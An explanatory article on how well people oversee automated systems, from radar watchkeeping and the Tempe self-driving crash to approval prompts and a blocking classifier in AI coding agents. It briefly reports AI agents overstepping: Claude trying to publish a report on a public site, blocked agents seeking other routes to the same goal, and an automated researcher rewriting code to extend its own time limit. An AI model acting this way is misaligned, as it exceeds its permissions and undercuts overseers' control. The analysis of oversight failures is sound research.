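# Human oversight of tasks delegated to automated systems: whether people keep monitoring

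## What is involved in overseeing a task given to a machine?

Human oversight of automation means watching a machine carry out a task and correcting it when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, radiologists with software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, and programmers with AI systems that write code. In each case, a person delegates the task but remains responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. This person, the overseer, may be a professional operator, a reviewer in another office, or the user who asked for the work.

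Engineers call overseeing an automated task supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They take the name from the way a boss deals with staff. The boss gives a general instruction, and the staff turn it into detailed actions and send back a summary. Like the boss, someone who supervises a computer gives up the detail. They see the process only through the computer and cannot follow everything in it at once.

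One everyday example is a lift with automatic doors. The doors close by themselves, and the operator presses the "door open" button to reverse them if they see a passenger about to step in. An attendant who pulled the doors shut by hand would have had to watch them as part of the job. With automatic doors, the operator has almost nothing to do on most trips and is useful only in the few seconds when somebody is in the way.

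Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning something for the next plan. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a step between monitoring and intervening, which is diagnosing what has gone wrong. The supervisor still has these duties when the machine does the task well. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold the monitor responsible for the result.

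Because of AI agents, many people now oversee machines without having trained for it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little direction between them. In Claude Code, a typical programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user types a request, such as replacing an outdated component and getting the tests to pass again, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops before most edits, commands and network connections and asks the user to allow them, a request known as an approval prompt. Users can't start a large task in this mode and walk away, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

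In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for many of its customers, and it has since extended the change to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. For the user, this is a form of auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without the user's permission for each action. Anthropic still tells users in its documentation not to treat auto mode as a substitute for review on sensitive operations, so users remain overseers but get far fewer prompts to remind them of it.

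Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that the user who delegates a task wants it done but is also the person who is supposed to stop it. They connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

### From looking to repair

Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. Without the classifier, a user trying to prevent the leak would have had to look at the session while the command was visible, notice that the address was public, judge that this was a leak rather than a harmless workaround, decide to stop it, do so before the upload finished, and then confirm that nothing had gone out.

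Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a similar loop in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The intervention changes the situation, so the overseer returns to monitoring. The six steps used here divide that loop a little more finely, mainly because people fail to look and fail to notice for different reasons.

**Looking** helps only if there is something to see, and Gaube and colleagues point out that the relevant signs may be hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. When the signs are visible, the usual failure is complacency: checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated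 system, does so below some proper rate, and performance failures result. Under the third element, an overseer who never looks but happens to avoid any failures is not complacent. Merritt and colleagues call defining complacency by its results somewhat circular, and note the alternative of comparing how often people check with how often they should. This is cleaner, but someone has to work out the right rate.

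**Noticing** a fault is difficult because a person can look straight at it and not see it. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, the problem of telling meaningful signs from meaningless ones. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch, and it affects people who have too little to do. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts, so it comes from too many demands. The person may press "yes" without reading the command shown in the prompt. Some faults, called silent defects, cause no visible failure, so only someone who looks for them will find them. For example, a program may run without errors and pass its tests but charge the wrong rate of tax.

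**Judging** means working out what the odd thing is and how much it matters. Most odd things are harmless, and an overseer who halts the machine over every one causes a different kind of damage. Automation bias does much of its harm at this stage, though it can also impair noticing. It means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alarm, instead of looking for evidence oneself. This can lead to errors of commission, such as a nurse giving the dose on the screen although the chart contradicts it, and errors of omission, such as a nurse missing a failing patient because no alarm sounded. Roughly, complacency concerns how often someone checks and automation bias concerns what they accept as evidence, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping products of how people divide their attention.

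**Deciding** to act is different from knowing that something is wrong. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and intervening must not take too much effort, cost too much money or do too much damage to the overseer's reputation. Intervening here means stopping, overriding or correcting the system while it works. The typical failure is deferral, which means leaving a known problem for later, or for someone or something else, when one could fix it now. Deferral can be sensible when the problem is small. It can also look like action, as when an operator reports a fault to the developers and considers it dealt with, even though the report protects nobody until a developer acts on it.

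**Acting in time** depends on all the earlier steps, because each uses some of the time available to intervene. A lift operator has a second or two. A user watching an agent delete files may have even less, including the time needed to understand the command.

**Confirming the repair** is the last step. Pressing the button does not guarantee that the doors open. Agents also need checking because, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic says the alternative is generally safer, but an overseer who refuses one command and then stops watching has no way of knowing whether it is.

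### The arithmetic

Because every step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Take some invented but unremarkable figures. An overseer looks 60% of the time, notices half of the faults they look at, acts on 70% of the faults they notice, and is in time for 80% of those:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168

Out of 100 faults, the overseer stops about 17. The overseer misses 40 while looking elsewhere and another 30 while watching, notices nine but does not act, and responds too late to about four. This calculation uses a single figure for judging, deciding and acting, and it assumes that every repair works. If one repair in ten fails and nobody checks, the share of faults stopped drops to 15%.

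None of the four figures is scandalous. They average 65%, and a colleague watching this person at work would probably call them fairly conscientious. Yet five faults in six get through. Perfecting any one step helps less than one might hope:

| Step raised to 100% | Faults stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Looking | 28% |
| Noticing | 34% |
| Acting | 24% |
| Being in time | 21% |

The chance of catching a fault is the product of each step's chance of success, so if any step always fails, oversight fails too. For example, an overseer who notices every fault but has no authority to stop the machine can't prevent any of them. To catch 90% of faults with four equally reliable steps, each step has to succeed more than 97% of the time.

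The calculation is simplified in a few important ways. Each figure has to describe only the faults that survived the previous step, so one cannot multiply a rate of looking measured in a cockpit by a rate of noticing measured in a hospital. The calculation also gives each fault only one chance of discovery. A fault that remains in view may get a second look, and two fully independent passes would raise 17% to about 31%, although a person who missed a fault because they did not know what it looked like will probably miss it again. Finally, it counts a misspelt label and a leaked password as one fault each. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which is a better measure but harder to compute.

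### Approving, watching and reviewing

How likely each step is to succeed depends a good deal on when the overseer can act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates oversight at design time, at run time and at inspection time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which includes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, makes a similar division for agents. Users can steer an agent before it starts, for example by limiting the folders it may open or the money it may spend, which leaves less to oversee. They can then monitor the agent while it runs or audit it when it has finished. Passi and Singh count approval prompts as part of monitoring, but it helps to separate the two because answering a question is different work from keeping watch.

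When the overseer approves each action, as in Claude Code's Manual mode, the machine waits, so the user has time to intervene. The prompt also more or less ensures that the user looks, because it appears whether or not they were paying attention. The user still has to notice and judge problems repeatedly, usually with one command in view at a time. Whether it is safe to delete a folder, for example, may depend on whether the agent copied it two steps earlier. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user has to assess each step as an expert would while keeping in mind the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state.

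With the invented figures, if people always looked and the timing was always right, the share of faults stopped would rise from 17% to 35%, provided the rate of noticing stayed at 50%. If approval fatigue cut that rate to 20%, only 14% of faults would be stopped, slightly fewer than without the prompts.

A lift operator watches the machine with the power to interrupt it, as does a user who leaves an agent in auto mode and keeps an eye on the terminal. The machine doesn't wait for their approval, so they have to decide for themselves when to look, keep up with a plan that may change as they read it, and recognise when to step in. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approvals. A user who had stopped following the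 work must then reconstruct what happened before taking over, just when the agent has run into trouble.

Reviewing finished work lets people examine the whole result without hurrying. Claude Code has a mode for this too, in which the agent edits files in the project folder freely and the user reads through the changes afterwards. But reviewers cannot recall an email or a leaked file, so their review always comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. The amount to read can also be discouraging. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. And a finished result may show little about how the machine reached it. When Sakana AI tested its automated researcher, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to rewrite the code to extend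 the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone reading only the final results could easily have missed that.

Reviewing also depends on the overseer coming back to do it. An approval prompt stops the work until someone answers, but a list of changes can go unread without delaying anything.

Most real sessions mix these arrangements, and it is easy to mistake which one applies. In the mode for reviewing edits afterwards, Claude Code also runs several common file commands without asking, including the one that deletes files, as long as they stay inside the project folder. A user who expects a prompt before any deletion can therefore catch a mistaken deletion there only after it has happened.

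## Do people keep watching a machine that usually works?

During the Second World War, psychologists began measuring how long people can keep watch, because British radar operators were missing more signals the longer they sat at their screens. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for up to two hours. The pointer moved one step each second but occasionally jumped two, and the volunteers responded whenever they saw a double jump. They caught noticeably fewer after the first half-hour. Later researchers have found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people who supervise semi-automated trains, control industrial processes and look for intruders on computer networks.

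Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no other task and no machine to help them, most people who oversee automation have other work, and the machine handles most problems without them. Either difference might make people look less often, and the experiment that did most to establish the idea of complacency varied both.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people three jobs on a desktop flight simulator: steering by hand to stay on a target, managing the fuel, and taking responsibility for a set of engine readings. An automated routine checked the readings for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

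They did this for four half-hour sessions. For one group, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, high for some participants and low for others. For the other group, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, the groups' detection rates differed. People with the constant routine caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable one caught 82%.

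Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the engine readings to monitor. Participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

| | Steady routine | Changeable routine |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 33% | 82% |
| Monitoring only | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

The bottom row shows that people could see the malfunctions. The people with the least to do performed best, so idleness is an unlikely explanation for the misses. Both groups in the top row had the same three jobs, so a heavy workload isn't enough to explain the misses either. Detection fell to a third only when people had other work and an unchanging machine. They probably gave their attention to the tasks where it made a visible difference. Steering goes wrong within seconds if neglected, whereas the machine seemed to be handling the engine readings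 well.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did all three jobs by hand. That is more than double the 33% caught with automation. So people who could keep track of the engine readings while doing the other two jobs largely stopped once a machine was handling them.

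The two groups in this experiment differed in whether the routine's performance changed. The steady group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the result doesn't show that people stop watching a machine because it is good. An overseer has a reason to look again when a machine gets visibly worse every ten minutes, but not when it misses the same share of faults all afternoon, even if that share is large.

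The experiment measured detection, so the claim about where people were looking is an inference, but eye-tracking studies support it. Gouraud and colleagues cite several in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation than when working by hand. They also describe an Eastern Airlines flight whose crew, in clear weather, became absorbed in a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. The crew were busy with another task, and someone who starts an AI agent and turns to their email puts themselves in much the same position.

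### One failure, and wandering minds

Malfunctions were frequent in the 1993 simulator, but someone overseeing a reliable machine may wait months for one, and the first may be the only one that matters. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, therefore tested whether people caught a single failure. It compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one, and the complex one combined with other work. In the simple task and the combined work, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who monitored only the complex display did equally well in both periods.

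This complicates the idea that people monitor poorly because other work distracts them. People with the simple task had no other work, and they still got worse, much as Mackworth's volunteers did. Attention may lapse either because people have something more pressing to do or because they have so little to look at that their minds wander. Giving them a display demanding enough to hold their attention, and no other work, seems to avoid both problems, although few employers would pay for that arrangement.

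In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), sixteen employees of a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of encounters in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about what the person had been thinking about.

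In the first ten minutes, 30% of the answers were about something unrelated to the task, such as a memory or the last meal. In the last ten minutes, 47% were. Another third were only loosely related to the task, such as thoughts about how well the person was doing, so at most a fifth of the final answers described someone focused on the task. The bad autopilot was wrong two times in five. Participants trusted it less than the good one and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered about as often with either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people's minds wander simply because they trust the machine, although sixteen participants are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability.

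Pilots are prone to this too. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study of the approach to landing, in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system. The pilots tended to spend the time this freed thinking about unrelated matters, though in principle they could have used it to plan the rest of the flight.

Drivers also seem to relax physically. In another simulator experiment, 20 people rode on an automated highway in a car that kept its own distance from the vehicles around it. They were less physiologically active than in normal driving and reported less mental effort. When the system failed and they had to take over the speed control to avoid ending up ten centimetres from the car in front, only half of them did.

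That result, often cited as evidence of complacency, may reflect a failure to act more than a failure to watch. Participants rated the failure as the riskiest part of the experiment, and some of those who did nothing may have watched the gap close and waited for the car to respond. However, they gave these ratings after the ride, so the ratings cannot show what anybody noticed at the time.

### An aid that seemed to do no harm

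Four years before the flight simulator experiment, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) put 40 students in front of a mock radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each labeled with its altitude and speed. The students had 90 seconds to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would miss a few, and it missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

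Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone in both groups caught the early one. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that students with the aid would come to depend on it, and that more of them would overlook the second conflict it missed than the first. With only 20 students per group, the study could have missed a difference of perhaps 15 percentage points, but a difference as large as the one between 33% and 82% would have been obvious.

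The first time the aid missed a conflict, the students who had the aid took 28 seconds on average to find the conflict, compared with 14 seconds for the others, though a few very slow students account for much of the difference. By the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, which is no real difference. The students with the aid had hardly improved, and the gap closed because the others had slowed down, as people generally do on a long watch. Students had 90 seconds to find each conflict, so the extra 14 seconds did not change how many they caught, but it would have if the limit had been 20 seconds.

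The likely explanation for the null result is that the students had only one thing to look at. They had no aircraft to steer and no fuel to manage, so their situation resembled the bottom row of the table above. They also had to watch for a fault the aid did not cover, in which three Xs occasionally replaced the altitude in one of the labels. To catch the Xs they had to keep scanning the altitude figures, which also revealed conflicts, so the aid gave them no reason to stop scanning. Both groups found the Xs equally fast, missed none, and did not slow significantly over the two hours.

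On this reading, the two experiments agree fairly well. An aid reduces detection only slightly when the person overseeing it must look in the right place anyway, but substantially when that person has somewhere else to look.

### Experts, and whether complacency explains anything

Students and volunteers might simply be bad at this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found otherwise. Complacency appears in experts as well as novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. That is less surprising than it sounds. Practice makes a pilot better at flying and at reading the instruments, but each uneventful hour also gives the pilot another reason to think that the automated part can look after itself. (Whether that is a mistake or a sensible use of limited attention is a separate question, and the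 answer depends on what a missed fault would cost.)

Some safety researchers reject the concept of complacency altogether. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, a familiar word that sounds like an explanation. They objected that people define it by substituting other labels, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, and never break it down into measurable processes, so no evidence can count against it. This is a harsher criticism of the circularity that Merritt and colleagues noted.

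Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who had done much of the research on how people use automation, replied in 2008 that concepts of this kind are based on measurements and can be used to make predictions. The experiments largely support this. Thackray and Touchstone made a definite prediction about reliance on an aid, and it failed, so the idea can be tested. Later researchers specified when the effect should appear (with competing tasks and a machine whose performance does not change) and when it should not. Eye tracking can measure where people look, independently of whether they miss a fault.

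The objection is much stronger against accident reports than against experiments, which can compare an overseer who had an aid with one who didn't. An accident investigator usually has only one operator and one bad outcome, and can blame "complacency" whatever the operator was doing.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The operator was supposed to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had video of the operator's face for the whole trip. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled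 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually precise record of her failure to watch the road.

The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for nearly 11 of them (34%) the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car to cover a third of a mile at the 45 mph limit. It happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

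By the rough measure used earlier, she was monitoring quite well. Her eyes were off the console two-thirds of the time, more than the 60% assigned to the imaginary overseer who stopped 17 faults in 100. But the timing of her glances mattered more than the total. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, at almost the moment the car's sensors first picked up Herzberg, and looked up again with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react and avoid the collision.

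The car gave the operator almost no help. Its software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had designed it to hold off braking for one second without alerting the operator. The alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

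About 19 minutes earlier, the self-driving system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could respond when alerted, but Uber's design depended on her noticing a hazard without an alert, on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber had done little to monitor the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to monitor the driving and one to make notes. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought the second person had been a safeguard, both as another observer and as a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Each car also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation.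 Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Even with so few checks, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in under a year, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Newsday (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

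The NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel have a point here, because one definition that the report cites begins with "self-satisfaction", the kind of substitution they complained about. If complacency means that people check less as they get used to a machine, the obvious test is whether she looked down more on her seventy-third trip than on her first, but the NTSB's analysis of her glances covers only the last trip. She propped up a television show before setting off, which could mean that she had become complacent over months or that she had been bored from the start. The NTSB also said that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. That is too sweeping, given how well people did in the laboratory when monitoring was all they had to do. Apart from the tablet, monitoring was formally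 this operator's only task too, but she had brought a competing one with her.

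## When is it reasonable to check less?

Whether reduced checking is a failing depends on how much checking the situation called for. The Tempe operator, who was watching television in a car that could kill someone, was clearly checking too little. Most cases are less clear, and a manager who redoes every sum in a spreadsheet by hand is probably wasting time.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal overseer misses some faults. Suppose each fault stays on a screen for 20 seconds, and the overseer's other work is so important that the best policy is to look once a minute. They will catch only a third of the faults, even if they notice every fault that is on the screen when they look. People with the steady routine in the 1993 flight simulator also caught a third, but we can't tell from that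 number alone whether they looked too seldom. Moray and Inagaki consider overseers complacent only if they check less often than the best policy requires. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the system's design may be at fault.

Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have often measured complacency by whether people missed a fault or responded slowly, which doesn't account for how often they should have checked.

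Engineers had studied how often to check long before. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for deciding how long to wait between looks at a process, assuming that the supervisor readjusts the controls after each look. The supervisor estimates the value of a look in advance by averaging over what it might reveal. People don't seem to do this very well unaided. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each look and for their errors. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

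Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied the idea to complacency. They worked out the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with existing data on participants' behavior. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently but improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain these participants' poor monitoring.

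This is a fair objection to the idea that people gradually relax, but a weaker one to the idea that they check too little, because someone can improve throughout a session and still check too little at the end. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. That may be right for the simulator but can't be right in general, because a machine that never fails doesn't need checking.

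### What a check is worth

For a single piece of work, such as a block of code from an AI agent, the calculation is fairly easy. A check is worth making when:

chance that the check finds a fault × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent makes one fault in every 200 outputs, and a check finds half of the faults. A check takes three minutes, and a fault that slips through costs 600 minutes to put right. On average, a check saves:

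1/200 × 1/2 × 600 = 1.5 minutes

Checking all 200 outputs would take ten hours and prevent, on average, five hours of losses, so the overseer should skip it.

If a fault wastes 2,400 minutes, or a full working week, a check saves 6 minutes and the overseer should make it. The check stops being worthwhile when the loss falls below 1,200 minutes. If the loss is 600 minutes, a one-minute skim that finds 40% of faults is still worth doing because it saves 1.2 minutes, even though the longer check isn't.

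Both of these overseers can expect to let faults through, even though neither has done anything wrong. The one who skips every check has a 63% chance of passing on at least one fault in 200 outputs, and an investigator will later find that they checked nothing. The one who checks everything still misses half of the faults.

The calculation averages each loss against the time saved elsewhere, which is reasonable for a few hours of rework but not for a death. Also, the person who saves three minutes is often not the person who loses 600. A programmer who skips a check on a billing system saves their own time at the customers' risk, so they will check too little if they count only their own minutes.

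### What a clean record proves

A bigger difficulty is that the overseer isn't told that the fault rate is one in 200. They have to estimate it. Silent defects are found only by checking, so an overseer who stops checking can no longer tell whether the rate is low enough to justify stopping.

Suppose an overseer has checked 100 outputs and found no faults. If 3% of checks would find a fault in the long run, a clean run of 100 would still happen about one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record is compatible with a find rate of about 3%. At that rate, if a fault wastes 600 minutes, a check saves 18 minutes on average, six times as long as the check takes.

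| Checks with no fault found | Highest find rate still plausible | Saving per check at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 155 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 18 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 6 minutes |
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 minutes |

The overseer needs about 600 clean checks, or 30 hours of work, to be confident that a three-minute check isn't worth making. If a fault wastes 2,400 minutes, the overseer needs about 2,400 clean checks.

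That standard is strict, because the true rate is probably well below the highest plausible one. An overseer who starts with no idea of the find rate might consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 100 clean checks, they should put the chance of a find on the next check at 1 in 102, which makes that check worth nearly six minutes. They should stop after about 200 clean checks. Most overseers know more at the start, such as how the system has performed for other people, and may be able to stop sooner. But early checks are worth more than the simple calculation implies, because they also help the overseer decide whether to make later ones.

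People can draw confidence from much shorter records. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving a railway track team at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. The team had earlier walked back safely from their work site while trains were running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch without having the line blocked. They could learn almost nothing about the danger from one safe walk. The workers all agreed that complacency had played a part, and that word seems fair in this case.

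Records also go out of date. When a company updates the model behind an agent, the 100 clean checks apply to the old version. They are still some evidence about the new version if the update was small, but the overseer often can't tell how small it was, and may have only ten checks of the new version.

A change of task can alter every term in the calculation. The agent may make more mistakes on unfamiliar work, and the overseer may be worse at spotting them. Even if neither is true, a mistake may do more harm. For example, an agent that has tidied 100 test databases without trouble may be just as reliable on the live one, but a mistake there would do far more damage.

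### How people decide

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (eight students and four working professionals) about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees said they checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time or the AI had done well before. One would not use AI output directly for a high-value task. Another had examined the system's work at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

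This roughly matches the calculation. Higher stakes mean a larger loss, a deadline makes three minutes harder to spare, and past success is evidence that faults are rare. But a deadline doesn't make faults rarer or less harmful, and the interviewee who described rushing accepted that the work might be worse.

People are probably most likely to go wrong when they check less because of past success, since several interviewees judged success by whether the result seemed to work. One checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Another didn't go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". People who check this way can build up a long record of apparent success while missing defects that cause no obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues went on to test this problem in an experiment with 36 people.

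Some interviewees knew they were checking less. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and another said they deliberately paid less attention when a task didn't deserve more. Others realised only afterwards. One said they might not notice when they were really busy, and another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The difference matters because people who know they have stopped checking can decide when to start again. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each case is, and people can't report lapses they never discovered.

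Railway signallers have had much longer to learn their system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British signallers, each with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable. Signallers monitor the system and override it when they think they should, although it doesn't show which route it will set next. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes, a researcher recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing.

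On average, signallers spent 48% of the time purely monitoring and 9% intervening. Another 22% was "quiet time", when they did things like chat, read a newspaper or make tea. Quiet time ranged from 4% to 66%. It differed widely between signallers at the same workstation, even though the researcher observed them at the same time of day, with almost the same trains.

Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had more quiet time with those who had less. Signallers with more quiet time agreed more strongly that the automation was easy to understand, and were more willing to assume it was right when they doubted one of its decisions. Believing that a machine is easy to understand might be a good reason to leave it alone, but assuming it is right despite doubts is closer to faith, the term Balfe and colleagues use.

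Understanding a system can justify checking it less if the overseer knows where the faults are likely to be. Suppose the agent with one fault in 200 outputs makes 80% of its faults in a tenth of its outputs, and an experienced user can recognise those outputs. If a fault wastes 600 minutes, checking one of them saves 12 minutes on average. Checking any other output saves only 20 seconds, so the user can reasonably skip the other nine-tenths.

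The signallers seem to have made this kind of distinction. They all agreed that the automation performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. They tended to sit up and watch closely between interventions and sit back in quieter periods. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

However, the evidence linking understanding to quiet time is weak. It comes from comparing seven signallers with seven others on 19 statements. The groups differed on two statements, when about one difference would be expected by chance. The evidence on interventions is stronger, with differences on seven statements. Signallers who intervened less said they understood the automation better and trusted it more. But those who monitored a lot did not differ in trust from those who monitored little.

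Balfe and colleagues also asked signallers how well they understood the system, but did not test their answers or measure whether anyone missed a fault. The study therefore does not show whether the signaller with 66% quiet time knew when nothing would go wrong or was lucky that afternoon.

### Taking control and giving it back

The calculation so far has treated faults as independent, but an agent's errors can lead to more errors. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can then throw off its next diagnosis. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in records of 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of other tasks. In both sets, they predicted errors better when they took earlier ones into account. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the labels on the coding errors are provisional.

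If errors cluster, the right amount of checking changes from hour to hour. Yan and colleagues built a model in which a project either runs autonomously or has a person directing it with AI help. The supervisor chooses how much to check while in charge, and how urgently to take over or hand back. In simplified form, the rate of errors at any moment is:

baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × lingering effect of past errors

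Each error temporarily makes further errors more likely, and these effects add up. Checking weakens them, but even full effort leaves the baseline error rate unchanged. The supervisor also pays for human time, checking and each handover.

Yan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error in a simulation to find a good policy for sharing control between a human and an AI. In one example, the program became quicker to take control from the AI after errors. While the human was in control and no new errors appeared, it checked less and became quicker to hand the work back to the AI. By the model's own measure of benefits and drawbacks, this policy did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout.

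The best amount of human control varied widely. Under the standard settings, when the project started in autonomous mode, the person was in charge 46% of the time. Halving the tendency of errors to cause further errors cut this share to 0.9%, and raising that tendency by half increased the share to 74%. The cost of human time mattered almost as much. Raising it from 75% to 125% of the standard figure cut the human share from 76% to 14%. An organisation would need good estimates of both quantities to use such a model, and few are likely to have them.

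When handovers were harder, whoever started in charge stayed in charge longer, so human control fell in projects that began with the AI and rose in those that began with the person. Who starts in charge therefore matters more when it is hard to take over, for instance because the user has to reconstruct what the agent has been doing.

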